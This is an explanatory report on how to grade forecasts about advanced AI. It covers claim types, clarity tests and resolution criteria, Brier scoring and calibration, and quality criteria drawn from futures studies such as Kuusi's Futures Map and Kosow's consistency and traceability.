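# How to judge the quality of forecasts about advanced AI risks and capability thresholds

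## What is graded when a forecast is graded

A forecast is a statement about something that has not happened yet, or that nobody has yet been able to check. Researchers, companies, investors and journalists publish many forecasts about artificial intelligence, such as when machines will match people at most intellectual work, how likely AI is to cause a disaster, and whether the newest model is already dangerous. Other people plan budgets, laws and careers around them. Grading a forecast means judging how good it is. Waiting to see whether it comes true often fails for AI, because some forecasts concern events decades away and others are worded too loosely for anyone to say afterwards who was right. Readers who have to act this year also need a way to judge forecasts before the outcomes are known.

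### The kinds of claim

The simplest kind of forecast is a dated prediction that something will or will not happen by a certain time. For example, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, ruled out artificial general intelligence (AGI) for both 2026 and 2027 in the first item of his *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*. AGI is a loose term for AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

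A probability adds a degree of belief to a forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a repeated survey of experts called LEAP. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean commentary on how AGI predictions could be graded, reports that the experts gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI has arrived.

A trend projection extends a measured trend into the future. In March 2025, the writer Benjamin Todd projected what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if current trends continued. Todd (2026) revisited those projections in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that AI had progressed faster than he projected.

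A scenario is a story in which one development leads to the next. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes the arrival of superhuman AI and has two endings, one in which developers slow down and one in which they race. A scenario can contain many checkable predictions, and *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared some of those in *AI 2027* with what happened.

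A risk estimate attaches a probability to a harm. For example, a forecaster might estimate a 2 per cent chance each year that attackers steal the complete weights of a leading AI model. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so whoever has them has the model. A threshold claim is about a level of ability at which a developer or regulator says stronger safeguards are required. A company makes one when it announces that its new model cannot yet help a novice build a biological weapon, and that the stricter rules therefore do not apply. Unlike the other claims, threshold claims are often about the present, but outsiders may find them as hard to check as claims about 2040.

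A grader who mistakes one kind of forecast for another will grade unfairly. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later. They wanted to keep readers from taking the year in the title as a dated prediction. A forecaster's median is the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened, and it falls after the most likely year when they also give real weight to much later dates. Anyone who marks the scenario wrong because AGI doesn't appear in 2027 is grading a claim that Kokotajlo and colleagues did not make.

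### Explicitness, clarity and usefulness

Explicitness is how fully forecasters state their event, date, probability, assumptions, method and evidence. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, does well here. Lee recounts that in April 2026 the group revised one input, the doubling time for the length of task that AI can finish alone, from 5.5 months to 4–4.5 months. Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that can take over the coding at an AI company moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. If that date turns out badly wrong, readers can look for the step that failed.

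A forecast is clear if informed readers would agree on which outcomes would make it right or wrong. It can be explicit without being clear. *Nine AI predictions for 2026* (2026), from the AI news site Transformer, opens with the prediction that the AI bubble "will deflate — or actually pop". It supports this with figures for OpenAI's valuation, the revenue the industry would need by 2030 and the price of insuring Oracle's debt. But it sets no threshold for how far share prices would have to fall, or for how long, before the bubble has deflated, so two well-informed people could watch the same bad quarter and disagree about whether the prediction came true.

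A forecast can also be clear but lack a probability. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026), an annual survey of the field by Nathan Benaich of the investment firm Air Street Capital, closes with predictions for the coming year. One of the nine forecasts in *AI predictions for 2027* (State of AI Report, 2026) is that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a dispute rule assigning liability for purchases made by AI agents (programs that act on a user's behalf). Card companies publish their rules, so there should be little dispute about whether the forecast came true. But the list gives no probability for any of its nine forecasts.

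A forecast is useful if learning it could improve someone's decision. The card-rule forecast could help an online shop decide whether to accept orders from AI agents, because the shop would like to know who will bear the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing. Many forecasts are clear but would not help anyone make a decision. The State of AI Report (2026) concedes, in describing its grading method, that a forecaster could score well by predicting that nothing unusual will happen, and that nobody would learn anything from it.

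Accuracy, the match between the forecast and what happened, is separate from all of these. In 2025, for example, the report predicted that a major retailer would disclose that more than 5 per cent of its online sales came from checkout by AI agents, and that spending on agent advertising would reach $5 billion. A year later Benaich's team could not confirm either figure and recorded a miss. Lee still calls this the most useful forecast of its year, because readers could learn from the numerical threshold that agents had begun to shop, but on a small scale.

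One prediction from 2018 was that deep learning (the technique behind nearly all current AI) would continue to dominate the discussion, with no major alternatives appearing. The State of AI Report graded it "partial", with the note "Yes, but not entirely clear how to evaluate this." The prediction seems right, but whatever alternative a critic pointed to, a defender could have replied that it was not a major one. A reader who only counts successes would rank this forecast above the one about shopping, even though the shopping forecast is more useful to learn from.

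### The clarity test and resolution criteria

Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, proposed a test of a forecast's clarity that can be applied before the outcome is known. A forecast passes if a clairvoyant who knows every future fact, but cannot make judgement calls, could say whether the event happened without asking what the forecaster meant.

The report's 2021 prediction that the market value of the chip-equipment maker ASML would reach $500 billion passes easily, since the clairvoyant only has to look up a number. (It was about $165 billion in October 2022.) One of the new predictions, that an autonomous AI team will beat human-led model research given equal time and compute, does not pass. The wording does not specify what the team must do better or, as Lee asks, who would decide. Even complete knowledge of the future would not settle this, because the forecaster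 has not chosen a criterion or a judge.

People may still be unable to grade a forecast that passes the test. The report also predicts that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a closed model from a leading laboratory. The clairvoyant would know whether this happened, but Lee points out that human graders depend on somebody disclosing it.

A forecast that people intend to score also needs resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding how the question is settled. Good criteria specify what source counts as evidence, exactly when the deadline falls, who rules on disputes, and how the question resolves if the evidence never appears. Forecasters tend to discover missing rules late. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster's review of predictions made that January, contains a typical case. The forecaster had predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics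 journal, and assumed the prediction had failed after a run of news about machine-proved theorems. On inspection, the outcome was more ambiguous. Criteria for such a prediction would need to specify which journals count as "top", whether acceptance is enough or the paper must be in print, and how much help a human co-author may give.

### Rewriting "AGI 2027"

The last of the nine forecasts in the State of AI Report is just "AGI 2027," with no definition. According to Lee, the explanatory page adds only that progress is fast enough to expect AGI in 2027. This is odd, because the report describes each of its predictions as having "a named event, a threshold, a deadline".

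When a forecast doesn't define AGI, readers supply their own definitions. etnet's *2027年AI從「人類的輔助工具」蛻變為「自主決策的實體」* (2026), a Hong Kong business column, said the report predicts with great certainty an AI that surpasses the broad level of human intelligence. The columnist added both the definition and the certainty. Marcus has predicted the opposite, so in January 2028 he and Benaich could both claim to have been right, each using his own definition of AGI.

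Repairing the forecast starts with its verb and deadline, for example "AGI will exist by 31 December 2027." The date still has to be decided, because the nine forecasts cover the twelve months after October 2026, and the next edition, if it keeps to the usual autumn date, will grade them before 2027 ends. The team has had this problem before, when it had to grade a prediction about the November 2026 American elections in October, before the vote. A fixed deadline also gives the forecaster no credit for being nearly right, so AGI in January 2028 would count as a failure, just as AGI in 2060 would.

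The event being forecast also needs a definition, and LEAP has one that could serve. In Lee's summary, AGI is AI that outperforms an expert in the top tenth of the field at 90 per cent of non-physical tasks, for no more than five times what the human costs. But this excludes everything else people mean by the word, including skill with physical objects and any looser sense in which today's systems might already qualify. Using it would probably also change whether the forecast is true. LEAP's experts, using this definition, gave a median date of 2050 even on the assumption that AGI comes before 2100. Benaich may never have meant anything so demanding, and a grader who inserts the definition is grading a different forecast.

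Lee argues that leaving AGI undefined may be the honest course, because nobody agrees on what it is and choosing a definition more or less determines the answer. He also suggests that the line is closer to a proclamation for the report's tenth year than to a measurement. His point about definitions is fair, but it doesn't justify giving a date without one. Forecasters can't have a view about the year an event will occur unless they have a particular event in mind. If they have several in mind, they can list them with a date for each.

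A clairvoyant still couldn't settle the question without knowing which tasks count, who is in the top tenth, and who decides whether the machine did better. One solution is to use a vote. LEAP's own question depends on whether most of its panel will agree that AGI has arrived, which a clairvoyant could determine by counting votes. But the forecast is then about what a group of experts will come to believe, and experts can be slow to change their minds or influenced by fashion. The other solution is a test with fixed tasks and judges who don't know which work is the machine's. This keeps the forecast about machines but leaves out whatever doesn't fit into a test, such as running a project for a year or noticing that the assignment was a mistake.

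Forecasters who build models face the same trade-off. The AI Futures Project, in its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), considers two measures of progress towards automated coding: the length of task that AI can complete, and "uplift", meaning how much AI speeds up programmers' work. Task length is easier to measure, but the group gives uplift more weight, partly because it is clearer what level of uplift would correspond to full automation.

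Two things remain: a rule for missing evidence, and a probability. With those added, the forecast might run as follows.

> By the end of 31 December 2027 (UTC), testing body X will have published a result in which one AI system, without human help, wins at least 90 of 100 tasks. X picks the tasks at random from list Y of non-physical professional tasks, and has a professional in the top tenth of ranking Z do each one too. The system wins a task if at least two of three judges, who do not know which work is whose, prefer its work, and if that work cost no more than five times the professional's fee. If X publishes no such result by the deadline, the answer is no. The forecast probability is 0.7.

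Once the forecaster replaces X, Y and Z with real names, the clairvoyant can answer. (The 0.7 is invented for the arithmetic below.) Lawyers could still find gaps, and no wording outside mathematics closes them all, but the statement only needs to be clear enough for the decision at hand.

Under the rule about missing evidence, a forecast can fail even though the event it was meant to predict has happened. This occurs if a company builds such a system and keeps it in-house, or if X runs out of money. For somebody worried about the dangers of AI, a powerful system that no outsider has tested may be the most important case. A forecaster who gives a probability such as 0.7 can no longer claim to have simply been right, but the forecast can now be scored.

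### Scoring a probability

The usual formula comes from Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. Write p for the stated probability and o for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Over N forecasts,

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way. An unqualified "AGI 2027", read literally as a probability of 1, would score a perfect 0 if right and the worst possible 1 if wrong.

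Why square the gap? Suppose a forecaster privately believes that the event has probability q, and wonders which p to announce. The score will be (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q, so the forecaster expects

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on p. The term before it is a square, so it is never negative and vanishes only at p = q. The forecaster therefore expects the best score by announcing exactly what he or she believes, and a scoring formula with this property is called proper. A formula that looks just as sensible can lack it. Take the plain gap between p and o, without the square, and a forecaster who believes 0.7:

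| Announced probability | Expected squared gap | Expected plain gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Under the plain gap it pays to claim certainty. Anybody who ranks forecasters that way is teaching them to exaggerate.

Calibration is a narrower property, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70 per cent chance, about 70 per cent of them happen. A forecaster can easily be calibrated without helping anyone. Suppose 40 of 100 events happen. A forecaster who gives every event a probability of 0.4 is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.24. A colleague gives 50 of the same events a probability of 0.7, and 35 of them happen. The colleague gives the other 50 a probability of 0.1, and 5 of them happen. The colleague is also calibrated,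 but has a better score of 0.15 and has told people which events to prepare for. The constant 0.4 is an example of a baseline, a simple forecast to compare with a more elaborate one.

The Brier score is weak at distinguishing between estimates of small risks, even when the difference matters for policy. If one forecaster puts the yearly chance of some catastrophe at 1 per cent and another puts it at 0.1 per cent, a government might spend very different sums depending on which it believes. Yet in a year without a catastrophe, the two forecasters score 0.0001 and 0.000001. Even if 1 per cent is exactly right, the first forecaster can expect to lead by only 0.00008 a year.

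### Why some grading has to come first

Every number above depends on the outcome, o, so none can be calculated until the event happens or the deadline passes. Even then, a single outcome is weak evidence of a forecast's quality, because an event that happens is compatible with a stated probability of 0.7 and with one of 0.4. Scores become informative over many settled forecasts, and forecasts about advanced AI settle slowly. By the time LEAP's median of 2050 can be checked, the decisions it could have informed will already have been made.

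Some forecasts never get an outcome that can be used to grade them. If a laboratory reads a forecast of disaster and cancels a release, the disaster does not occur, and mechanical scoring counts the warning as an error. A conditional forecast ("if the company releases this model without safeguards, then…") cannot be scored if its condition is never met. If a forecast that AI will kill everyone came true, no one could record the outcome.

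A reader can examine the forecast itself on the day it appears, checking its wording, stated grounds, method and the decision it is supposed to inform. Lee did this on a small scale in November 2026, when he sorted the nine predictions in the State of AI Report by how easily someone could grade them a year later from public material. He could do this without knowing what would happen in 2027. He rated four as easy, including the card-company rule, and two as middling because they depend on whether victims disclose an incident. He rated two as hard because they have no agreed measure, and judged "AGI 2027" impossible to grade. He worked alone, however, and a second reader might well have rated the stolen-weights prediction as hard.

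## Quality criteria from futures studies

Futures researchers have tried for decades to judge work about the future before anyone knows how things turn out. They study possible, probable and desirable futures, mostly for governments and companies. They rarely publish short, dated predictions like the nine that Lee sorted. More often they write scenarios or run Delphi surveys, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and read one another's arguments between rounds. Most of their quality standards therefore concern the reasoning behind an account of the future, the process that produced it, and how it helps the people who use it.

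### Why accuracy could not be the only standard

Knowledge is conventionally defined as a true belief with a good justification. Kuusi, Cuhls and Steinmüller argue in *Quality Criteria for Scientific Futures Research* (2015) that until a forecast's date arrives, a critic can examine only its justification.

People also respond to forecasts: as the futurist Theodore Gordon wrote, there is one future without action and a different one with it.

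Scenarios are also difficult to judge because most people who write them don't claim that they will come true. Herman Kahn, who gave the field its classic definition, described scenarios as hypothetical sequences of events that draw attention to causes and points of decision. In *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, Wiek, Keeler and colleagues argue that knowledge about the future needs different quality criteria from knowledge about the past and present, and that researchers can choose the criteria according to what the knowledge is for.

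Accuracy still matters. If a city builds its hospitals around a scenario and the expected patients don't come, it will have more hospital capacity in 2040 than it needs.

### Amara's plausible links, and Kuusi's objection

The futurist Roy Amara argued early on that nobody can validate a forecast the way a scientist tests a hypothesis, and that forecasters should instead show plausible links between the information they have now and the outcome they project. "The most useful indicator is not necessarily whether the forecast was on target," he wrote. Someone who picks the year of AGI by rolling dice may be right, but readers have no reason to believe the forecast beforehand and can learn nothing from it if it fails.

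Amara's questions depend on whether the forecaster describes a future as possible, preferred or probable. A possible future must be consistent with known physical principles and with itself. For a preferred future, readers should be able to see which goals the forecaster values, how the forecaster weighs the present against the future, and who would gain or lose. For a probable future, Amara asks whether the method gives the same result when repeated under the same conditions and under different ones, and whether the result holds when the assumptions change.

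He called this last test informational reproducibility. He took the idea from experiments, in which the same inputs give the same outputs within a known measurement error. In his view, a scenario is strongest when different people using different methods arrive at it. A grader could apply the test to a forecast of automated coding by rerunning the forecaster's model, changing one input, and giving the question to another team with another method. Agreement between the teams is weaker evidence if they share data, because two models that start from the same measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete will tend to agree even if the measurements are misleading.

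Jerome Glenn of the Millennium Project, an international network of futurists, doubts that futures research can be reproducible. He argues that two groups with different values and experience will get different results even when they apply the same methods to the same subject, and he gives this as one reason the field is not a science. Kuusi and colleagues answer that the argument makes little sense once researchers have specified whom they are working for. Specifying this helps with disagreements about values, but two teams working for the same ministry could still disagree about which facts matter and what causes what.

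Amara began from the thesis that the future is not predictable. Osmo Kuusi, a Finnish futures researcher, considers this a misleading slogan that many futurists have parroted. He would replace it with the claim that we can predict the future only if we know the causal processes that define it. Astronomers know these processes for the planets, so they can calculate the planets' future positions. Kuusi thinks engineers can usually predict how a new technology will behave in a given setting, but not what people will use it for. People and organisations learn, so they may abandon even a habit they have always followed.

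Until they do, their habits can support quite precise forecasts. Kuusi gives the example of a commuter who prefers to drive, takes the train if the car is unavailable, and cycles only if both fail. If the car is unavailable with probability 0.1 and the train with probability 0.01, the chance of needing the bicycle on any one trip is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The chance of needing it at least once in 50 trips is

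1 − (1 − 0.001)^50 ≈ 0.049

Kuusi puts the probability slightly above 0.05, a common cut-off in statistics, and concludes that a commuter who looks 50 trips ahead should include the bicycle in their plans. The probability passes 0.05 only at the 52nd trip. This error is harmless, but the calculation also assumes that the car and the train fail independently, and a snowstorm could stop both on the same morning. Because Kuusi states every step, a reader can find this assumption and change it.

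AI doesn't fit neatly into his division between systems that learn and systems that don't. A finished model's weights may never change again, but its developers often cannot predict what the next training run will produce.

### The Futures Map

Kuusi and two colleagues use the term Futures Map for the combined output of a futures study. The map includes all the pictures of the future that the researchers identified, the paths connecting them with the present, and judgements about when each future could arrive, whether it is possible and how desirable it would be. A scenario is one path on the map. Kuusi and colleagues do not call a study "futures research" if it collects recent facts in favour of one future and ignores similar facts that point elsewhere.

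They separate the quality of the process from the quality of the result. Internal validity is the soundness of the process, which they check with questions borrowed from a European expert group on foresight. What is the aim, and is there a hidden agenda? What kind of activity suits the issue and the time span? How wide should the search be? Which methods fit, and who will organise them? What should come out of each stage, and in what form?

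External validity is the quality of the map itself, and they propose six criteria for it. Each criterion compares two maps on the same topic, made for users with the same interests. If the maps are otherwise equal, the one that does better on that criterion is more valid. The short names below are this report's, added to make the criteria easier to follow.

| Criterion | One map is better than another if... |
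| --- | --- |
| Breadth | it contains more possible futures that might matter to its users |
| Relevance | it does more to identify the futures that matter most |
| Coverage | its scenarios fit, causally, with more of the relevant facts |
| Economy | it explains more facts per scenario |
| Reach | more of its users understand it |
| Depth of understanding | the key users understand it better |

Suppose researchers helping a city prepare for AI in its hospitals add a scenario in which the only supplier of the hospitals' diagnostic software goes bankrupt. Kuusi and colleagues would count the added breadth as an improvement even before anyone had examined the evidence for the scenario. They regard breadth as especially important to the identity of the field, because people use futures methods to find out what they don't know but need to know. To improve relevance, the researchers would have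 to correctly tell the city which scenarios deserve a contingency plan.

Coverage includes weak signals, the early and scattered signs of change that do not yet show up in statistics. Economy is a ratio:

economy = number of facts explained / number of scenarios

A map that explains 12 facts with 3 scenarios scores 4. A map that explains 18 facts with 6 scenarios scores 3; it is better on coverage but worse on economy. The three researchers cite weather forecasting as a success on both. In the 1950s forecasters had to allow for many possible developments over the next few days, but richer data and better models have since let them narrow the range.

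The ratio is less exact than it looks because nobody has decided what counts as one fact. "Chip sales rose in each of the last four quarters" could be one fact or four, and a map that explains nothing else would score four times as high if the statement were counted as four.

The last two criteria concern the map's users. A map that uses simple metaphors can reach many people, but it may leave out complications they will later wish they had known about. A specialist version may serve the key users better. Kuusi and colleagues even allow that some clients will want a map their competitors cannot understand. A company's confidential forecast of its own AI progress could do very well on this criterion without informing anyone outside the company.

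All six criteria rest on the idea that a good map lets users make choices they will not regret. Asking users what they consider relevant isn't enough to produce such a map. The three researchers give the example of people who died of lung cancer in the 1950s, many of whom would probably have stopped smoking if they had known what doctors know now. A map that included the danger would have been better for a smoker, even one who dismissed it.

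Some of the criteria conflict. Each new scenario adds breadth but lowers economy unless it also explains enough new facts, and a map written for specialists may be hard for general readers to follow. Kuusi, Cuhls and Steinmüller accept that no map can be excellent in every respect. They rank one map above another only if it is better on at least one criterion and as good on all the others.

This leaves most pairs of maps unranked. If there were no ties and each criterion were an independent coin toss between the two maps, one map would be better on all six in only 2 × (1/2)^6 = 1/32 of cases, about 3 per cent. Real criteria are not independent coin tosses, but a client choosing between two studies will usually still have to decide which criteria matter more.

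Kuusi and colleagues also rated eight research methods from 0 to 6 on each criterion. Scenario writing received 6 for breadth and 2 for economy, while regression analysis, which fits a statistical relationship to past data, received the reverse. The pattern is believable, but they call the ratings "very questionable and subjective" and suggest that researchers use such a table mainly to set targets for their own projects.

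### A trial on a Finnish technology ranking

Vasamo, a Finnish foresight researcher, applied the criteria to the Radical Technology Inquirer, a tool that the Finnish Parliament's Committee for the Future published in 2013 to help guide national research spending. Its developers ranked 100 groups of emerging technologies by how much they might change 20 areas of demand, including automated passenger traffic, personalised healthcare and individual learning. They collected candidates in an open Facebook discussion, for which about 600 people registered and in which about 100 were active. The developers then chose and scored the 100 technology groups themselves.

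The score multiplies two sums:

score = (sum of impacts on the 20 areas) × (maturity + scientific promise + market R&D + national competence + market access)

Each impact scores 20, 10, 5, 3 or 1. Maturity runs from 1 to 4, scientific promise from 0 to 2, market research and development from 0 to 1, national competence from 0 to 1, and access to markets from 0 to 3. A technology with impacts of 20, 10 and 5 has a first sum of 35. If it also scores 3 for maturity, 1 for promise, 1 for market research and development, 0 for competence and 2 for access, its second sum is 7 and its total is 35 × 7 = 245. Because the weights are published, an outsider can see that market access can change the second sum by three points, as much as maturity can, although Vasamo writes that maturity has double the weight of the other four factors.

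Vasamo judged the tool quite strong on breadth, relevance, coverage and economy. It was weaker on the two criteria about understanding, because the report and spreadsheet of results did little to help lay readers see the pattern, and people had to ask the developers for the spreadsheet. Using the questions about process, Vasamo found more specific faults in the Facebook discussion. It was in Finnish, it excluded experts without an account, and most members used their real names, although earlier research had suggested that anonymous participants produce more varied ideas.

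These findings are useful, and the developers could act on most of them. Vasamo was more reserved about the criteria themselves, finding that the process questions prompted reflection but provided no rules, guidelines or checklist. The trial also didn't test the main feature of the external criteria, which is that they compare two maps. Vasamo had only one map, so "quite strong" meant strong in the opinion of one evaluator. The trial also wasn't independent of the people who devised the criteria, since Kuusi, who was one of them, had been a permanent adviser to the committee that published the tool.

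The trial did not address accuracy either. The list was limited to technologies expected to reach the market by 2020 and have vast effects by 2030. The 2020 condition can now be checked, but a tool could do well on all six criteria even if many of its 100 technologies had missed that date.

### Standards for argument and criticism

The Netzwerk Zukunftsforschung, an association of futures researchers in German-speaking countries, produced a longer list of standards. Seven members formed a task force in 2010, and ten more experts joined them to write a handbook, *Standards and quality criteria of futures research* (Gerhold, Holtmannspötter and colleagues, 2015). The list has 18 standards in three groups. Gerhold and Schuell (2018) explain in *Standards and Quality Criteria for Futures Research* that these groups correspond to three principles.

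The first group of criteria covers what is specific to research about the future. Researchers should present their results as images of the future constructed from present knowledge, and keep possible, probable and preferable futures separate. They should also open their assumptions to debate, keep in mind the decisions the study is meant to inform, draw on several disciplines, and involve people outside science with practical knowledge of the subject. Keeping the three kinds of future separate would help readers who might otherwise take *AI 2027* as a firm prediction.

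The standards in the second group apply to any good research: explicit aims, reasoning that outsiders can follow step by step, a theoretical basis, suitable methods, careful use of concepts, scientific relevance and a code of conduct. The third group concerns practical value. Researchers should produce something their clients can use, know who those clients are, present results in a form that is easy to pass on, identify possible courses of action, and manage the project well.

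Armin Grunwald, a philosopher of technology, wrote the handbook's chapter on validation by argument, which is the closest substitute for a test against reality. He treats a picture of the future as a combination of knowledge, expectations, hopes and fears that a researcher has put together. Critics can ask today whether a given part is established knowledge or somebody's hope, and whether the parts fit with each other and with what people know from elsewhere. This only works if critics can see the parts, and Grunwald complains that researchers often base energy scenarios on models that are not public.

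An argument can go unrefuted simply because nobody competent has criticised it. Shala, who also writes about quality in futures research, addresses this problem using the work of the philosopher Helen Longino. Futures researchers cannot reach objectivity by testing hypotheses against observations, so Shala looks for it in how a research community handles criticism. Rolin (2021) lists Longino's four norms for such a community: publicly recognised venues, where critics can publish; uptake of criticism, which means the community should change its views in response to good objections; shared standards, which everyone should know and use to judge each other's work; and tempered equality of intellectual authority, which means a person's rank should not settle the matter.

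A grader can check some of this from the public record of an AI forecast, including whether the forecasters published their reasoning where critics could answer it and whether they revised anything afterwards. But a community can follow all four norms and still share a blind spot if nearly everyone in it has the same background. Shala claims only that criticism limits the influence of personal preference, without removing it.

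Experts also sometimes hold back what they believe. Kuusi calls a person's habits about this their "information policy". An employee of an AI company might give a survey a later date for AGI than they actually expect, or an earlier one if the company is raising money. Kuusi recommends having a carefully selected panel of 15 to 40 experts argue anonymously, because in his experience the other panellists' comments do the most to expose such biases.

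### Kosow on consistency and traceability

Kosow, who studies how people construct scenarios, made two of the common ideals specific enough to apply. She studied "story and simulation", a method widely used in environmental research. Researchers write storylines about the future, translate them into numbers, run a computer model on the numbers, and then revise the storylines. Critics object that the writers leave many of their assumptions unstated and that outsiders can't see how the computer models work.

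Under her traceability criterion, a user should be able to find out which developments the researchers considered, how they assumed these developments affect one another, how they combined them into each scenario, and why they chose this set instead of a larger or different one. Traceability depends on the user as well as the document. A modeller may follow the simulation easily but struggle to follow the storylines, and people who took part in the project can trace more than outsiders can.

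Kosow distinguishes four kinds of consistency:

- Within one scenario, the assumptions should not contradict each other.
- Within a set, the scenarios should be consistent with one another, for instance because they all rest on the same account of how the main factors interact.
- Between different forms of a scenario, the story and the numbers should match. If the story says that export controls have made chips scarce, the spreadsheet should not have computing power doubling every six months.
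- Between the underlying models, the writers' picture of the system and the computer model should have the same boundaries, parts and connections.

She studied two projects that used cross-impact balance analysis to improve on the usual method. In this technique, experts judge how strongly each development in a pair would promote or hinder the other. A calculation then keeps only the combinations of developments that support one another on balance.

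The calculation can be done by hand for an invented case with two factors, AI accidents (many or few) and regulation (strict or loose). Suppose the experts judge that many accidents lead to strict rules, few accidents lead to loose rules, strict rules lead to few accidents, and loose rules lead to many. None of the four combinations passes the consistency test. Strict rules with few accidents fails because few accidents favour loose rules, and loose rules with few accidents fails because loose rules favour many accidents. The other two combinations fail for similar reasons. Yet the world would always be in one of the four states, probably moving towards the next. Some critics of the consistency standard make this objection more generally, arguing that an inconsistency in a system that adapts can be a sign that something is about to change.

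One of Kosow's two projects prepared data for environmental models of Germany in 2030, and the other produced scenarios for Lima's water management up to 2040. She drew on 32 interviews, project documents and her observation of participants. In both projects, people could easily trace the assumptions about individual developments. Outsiders and people unfamiliar with the method had much more trouble tracing how the developments were assumed to interact, how the researchers had composed each scenario, and why they had picked those scenarios.

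The scenarios were mostly consistent internally, but neither project achieved full consistency between the underlying models. In Lima, the team abandoned the calculated structure for one of its four scenarios so that the group working on the scenarios would support the final set. That may have been sensible, since people are unlikely to use scenarios they reject, but it shows that consistency and usefulness can conflict. Kosow also found that the two criteria mattered little to most participants, who may have been judging the scenarios by more practical standards.

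Consistency checks can reveal faults in a set of scenarios. Schweizer and Kriegler, whose work Kosow cites, examined the storylines behind a set of emissions scenarios from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The storylines varied widely in internal consistency, and the set left out several fully consistent scenarios.

Kosow left out consistency with current knowledge because she did not want to penalise scenarios for departing from the past. The people in her case studies cared about it anyway, and she concluded that later studies might need to add it. Kuusi goes further and treats the clash between a person's model and new data as the point where learning happens. Graders of AI forecasts can hardly skip this check. An internally consistent scenario in which AI reaches some ability in 2028 is still out of date if a system already has that ability.

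### Creativity as a criterion

A scenario can be consistent and traceable but still only repeat the last crisis. Curnin, Brooks and Brooks (2025) address this in *The Scenario Quality Assessment Method* by including creativity among their criteria, alongside the critical thinking that other frameworks emphasise. They drew the criteria from the literature on futures and foresight and adapted them to crisis management, where officials use scenarios to prepare for emergencies. They then had scholars and practitioners try out the method to measure rater agreement before applying it to a larger collection of scenarios.

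Few of the other frameworks in this section were tested for agreement between raters. A criterion such as creativity needs this test because officials can disagree about whether a scenario is imaginative or useless. Agreement would show that raters understand the criteria in the same way, but researchers would have to compare decisions to find out whether highly rated scenarios lead to better ones in an emergency.

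Researchers who study intelligence analysts judge scenarios by different criteria. In *Scenario generation and scenario quality using the cone of plausibility*, they trained people in a standard technique for generating scenarios and examined the results for completeness, relevance, plausibility, coherence and transparency, but not creativity.

### How the frameworks treat clarity

Most of these frameworks have a lot to offer on explicitness and usefulness, and little on clarity.

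| Framework | Explicitness | Clarity | Usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amara | Links from evidence to outcome; the author's values | Internal consistency, but no test of wording | Gains and losses for the people affected |
| Futures Map (Kuusi and colleagues) | Facts and causes behind the scenarios | Whether users understand the map | Relevance; choices that users will not regret |
| German standards (Gerhold and colleagues) | Aims, assumptions and each step of the reasoning | Careful concepts; possible, probable and preferable futures kept apart | Results that clients can understand and act on |
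| Kosow | All four parts of traceability | Agreement between story and numbers | Outside the two criteria |
| Shala, after Longino | Assumptions exposed to public criticism | Shared standards among critics | No direct criterion |
| Scenario Quality Assessment Method (Curnin and colleagues) | Critical thinking about the scenario | Agreement between raters about quality | Preparation for crises; creativity |

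A reader can understand a scenario without knowing what would make it wrong. For example, a researcher could build a scenario around Transformer's prediction that the AI bubble will deflate, with public assumptions, no contradictions and a clear message for pension funds. That scenario could do well under every framework in the table and still fail Howard's clarity test.

Kosow's comparison of stories with numbers comes closest to solving this problem. To run a simulation, the researcher has to replace "deflates" with something like a 40 per cent fall in share prices lasting six months. Once the published scenario includes that number, readers can use it to judge the outcome.

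The criteria themselves are also unclear. "Most relevant", "sufficiently plausible" and "theoretically sound" have no agreed scale, so a grader who calls a study strong may be applying a lower standard than another grader. Users of the Futures Map partly avoid this problem by comparing two maps instead of giving marks, but they still need to agree on which map is better.

### Validating the whole set

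A scenario that passes all these checks can still be false. Consistency rules out some impossible futures and traceability lets readers examine the premises, but neither makes the premises true. For example, suppose an electricity shortage halts AI progress in 2028 in one scenario, while in another progress speeds up that year because AI has taken over much of the research. Both scenarios can be free of contradictions and fully documented, but at most one can happen.

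Kuusi, Cuhls and Steinmüller reply that researchers should validate the whole map rather than a single path on it. Their example is a study of the energy market in 2030, during which a Chinese firm starts to sell very cheap solar panels. In one scenario, renewable energy spreads and the world uses far less oil. In another, Saudi Arabia pumps more oil to keep energy buyers from switching. The news makes both scenarios more plausible, although they contradict each other. The researchers should therefore not claim that either scenario is now right, but the map as a whole is better because it accounts for the new fact.

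The reply is a good defence of scenario work against the complaint that most scenarios never happen. It also changes the claim under test. With futures P₁ to Pₙ on the map, the researchers assert only that at least one of them will occur:

P₁ or P₂ or ... or Pₙ

Suppose a map contains three mutually exclusive futures, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The chance that one of them happens is 0.7. Adding a fourth with a probability of 0.1 raises this to 0.8, and a researcher who keeps adding futures can bring it as close to 1 as they like. The map will then almost certainly include the future that happens, but it will barely help its users decide what to prepare for. The economy criterion is supposed to prevent this, but nobody has worked out how much economy a researcher should give up for a given gain in breadth.

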